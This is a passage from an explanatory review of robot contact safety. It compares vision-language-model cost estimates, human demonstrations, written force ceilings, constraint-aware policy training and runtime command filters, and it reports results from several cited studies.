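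In 20 simulated scenes, this method succeeded in 73.75% of trials, while the same planner succeeded in only 15.75% when it had to look for a path without collisions. When Ling and colleagues set the penalty for touching any object to zero, the planner still succeeded in 65% of trials. Allowing contact therefore accounts for about 49 percentage points of the improvement, and the model's estimates of which objects are fragile add about 9.

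The definition of success was also fairly lenient. A human annotator marked one or two objects in each scene as unsafe to disturb, and a trial could succeed as long as these moved less than 10 centimetres. The costs of all the objects touched also had to total less than 10, but the model itself assigned those costs.

Ling and colleagues asked 25 people to compare pairs of videos without knowing which method had produced each one. People generally preferred the motions planned with the model's costs. For one type of planner, they favoured these motions in 11 of 20 comparisons and the collision-free ones in 6, and had no preference in 3. These ratings show how people judged the finished motions, but not how they would judge the force, which viewers can't see. The object costs are the model's estimates, not measurements of what people accept.

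On a real arm, the method succeeded in 61% of trials. A planner called LAPP, which needs a person to say what it may hit, succeeded in 49% of trials with objects from its training and 40% with new ones. LAPP also did worse in simulation, which Ling and colleagues attribute mainly to it failing to find paths or pushing objects along in front of the arm. The difference in success rates therefore doesn't show that the model is better than a person at identifying acceptable contact.

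A model can infer that wine glasses are fragile because people have written a lot about them. It can't infer from a picture that a particular glass is an heirloom or that a plate has a crack through the back. A contact cost of 3 also doesn't correspond to a specific force in newtons. Ling and colleagues list costs that don't match people's preferences among the main causes of failure.

A robot can correct some of the model's mistakes by trying to push things. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Contact-Tolerant Motion Planning With Vision Language Models*, tested this on a wheeled robot. A model identifies obstacles that the robot may push, such as curtains and empty boxes. If a push fails, the robot marks the point of contact as untouchable, backs up and plans another route. This corrects mistakes about whether an object can move, but not about whether moving it does harm. If the model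 labeled a wine glass as pushable, the glass would tip over with almost no resistance, and the robot would have no reason to correct the label.

People can supply part of the missing information by demonstrating the contact, while a model provides the rules. Huang, Seita and Bıyık (2026) do this in *Beyond the End-Effector* for tasks in which a robot's hand is occupied and another part of its arm has to touch something, such as opening a coffee machine with its forearm while holding a cup of water upright.

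A person demonstrates each task ten times with a bare hand, and cameras record the position and direction of the contact. GPT-5.5 then reads the task description, chooses between two types of written constraint, and supplies the numbers. One type keeps part of the robot within a certain angle of a given direction, for instance to keep a cup upright. The other keeps part of the robot inside a box or sphere. The planner discards any trajectory that exceeds the tolerances, no matter how well it performs the contact.

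Constraints written by the model are easier to inspect than a penalty of 8 assigned to a glass. Someone can read that the cup may tilt by no more than 25 degrees and decide whether that is strict enough. But the planner can't enforce a necessary constraint that the model leaves out.

On four real tasks with these constraints, the robot succeeded in 78% of trials, compared with 33% for a method that learned the pose of one part of the arm from remote-control demonstrations. Both methods handled the constraints in the same way, so the difference comes from letting the planner choose which part of the arm makes contact, and possibly from the different demonstrations. It isn't evidence that the model chose good constraints. When Huang and colleagues added a second constraint to one task, the success rate stayed at 7 out of 10.

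Neither type of constraint can express a force limit. The planner can specify where the arm should touch the coffee machine, but not how hard, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the arm can press too hard or too lightly. To limit force, they would need another type of constraint, a source for the limit's value, and a controller that can respond to force.

### A written ceiling above a learned limit

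Written and learned limits can also work together. For each kind of contact, a robot could use whichever is lower:

$$F_{\max}=\min\big(\theta_{\text{learned}},\ \theta_{\text{written}}\big)$$

A written rule might limit the force for wiping plates on the counter to 15 newtons, based on tests with spare plates. In the earlier example, that force breaks one plate in 200.

| Contact | Learned limit | Written ceiling | Limit the robot uses |
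|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth on the plate, learned from people who felt the force | 9 N | 15 N | 9 N |
| Cloth on the plate, learned from people who couldn't feel it | 25 N | 15 N | 15 N |
| Arm on the sponge | 2 N | 5 N | 2 N |
| Arm on the wine glass, after one lucky brush | 0.2 N | 0 N | 0 N |

The ceiling keeps lucky demonstrations from raising the learned limit indefinitely. People can still adjust that limit below the ceiling, and a laboratory would only need to test the ceiling. But the ceiling, like any force limit, has to depend on the object.

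This arrangement doesn't correct learned limits that are too conservative. If a robot's learned limit is below the minimum force the task requires, the robot should detect this and ask a person for help.

A vision-language model could safely play a smaller part here if it could only lower a force limit. If it wrongly classified a plate as fragile, the robot would clean it less thoroughly, but wrongly classifying a glass as sturdy wouldn't permit any additional force. None of the experiments above tested this design.

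### Training and filtering with both

Peng and colleagues partly compare learning from demonstrations alone with learning from demonstrations and a written rule. They trained three vision-language-action policies on the same set of demonstrations that all obeyed the rule. One version of each policy received only the task instruction. The others also received the rule, either in ordinary language or in temporal logic. The table gives the percentage of simulated runs without a violation, counting only runs in which the robot touched an object in the task.

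| Task and policy | No written rule | Ordinary language | Temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar, π0.5 | 61.0 | 73.5 | 69.2 |
| Jar, GR00T N1.6 | 51.4 | 64.0 | 56.6 |
| Jar, SmolVLA | 30.3 | 41.6 | 33.3 |
| Stack, π0.5 | 69.7 | 61.5 | 62.7 |
| Stack, GR00T N1.6 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 40.5 |
| Stack, SmolVLA | 22.2 | 24.6 | 19.2 |

In the jar tasks, the robot had to close the jar before lifting it, and stating this rule helped all three policies. In the stacking tasks, where nothing could topple or fall, the results were mixed. Peng and colleagues suggest that a rule may help only if the policy is already competent enough to follow it. Even with the best wording, more than a quarter of the jar runs with contact broke a rule, because the policies treated the rule as just another input and nothing enforced it. The experiment didn't include an explicit learned limit or a limit on force.

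More demonstrations of the same kind may not solve the problem. For tasks such as putting objects into a cabinet, Peng and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations per task from 8 to 40, but the share of runs that π0.5 completed safely stayed close to zero. They suggest collecting demonstrations that include near-failures and recoveries instead.

*ManiGuard* also suggests using each violation as a cost when training a policy. This would give vision-language-action training the cost term that imitation lacks, but the engineer has to define the cost carefully. Once a violation occurs, *ManiGuard*'s state machine reports it at every remaining time step. If the cost sums these reports, toppling a glass at step 10 of a 1,000-step run gives a total cost of 991, while toppling it at step 990 gives 11. With a cost budget above zero, the policy could therefore reduce its cost by toppling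 the glass later. Counting each violation only once or setting the budget to zero avoids this.

The cost can come from a written rule or a learned limit, since the training algorithm needs only a number at each step. Constrained training doesn't guarantee good results, though. Mulkana and colleagues compared their reward with two constrained reinforcement learning methods in simulation. One method, which adjusts the weight of the penalty during training, exceeded the force limit in 0.2% of runs, the same rate as with their reward, but succeeded in only 55.6%. The other succeeded in 33.3% and exceeded the limit in 2.4%. Mulkana and colleagues had tuned the weights in their own reward for this task, so the results don't show that fixed penalties are better in general.

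A runtime filter, which checks each command before the robot carries it out, can enforce some limits more reliably than training. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* separates limits on the controller from limits on the resulting force. The policy requests a controller gain, which affects how stiffly the arm responds, and the controller guarantees that the gain stays within the written range by replacing any value outside it with the nearest permitted one.

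The force also depends on friction and on how the parts meet, so the controller can't simply replace one force with another, and the policy has to learn to stay within the force limit. In simulation, the policy completed 85.8% of insertions without exceeding that limit, compared with 50.1% for a controller with its gain fixed in the middle of the range.

Rules about the order of actions are easier for a filter to enforce than rules about damage. To keep an open jar on the counter, the filter only has to check that the lid is closed before letting the robot lift the jar. To keep a glass upright, it has to act before the glass topples, either by predicting the fall or by keeping the arm's push below a third of a newton.
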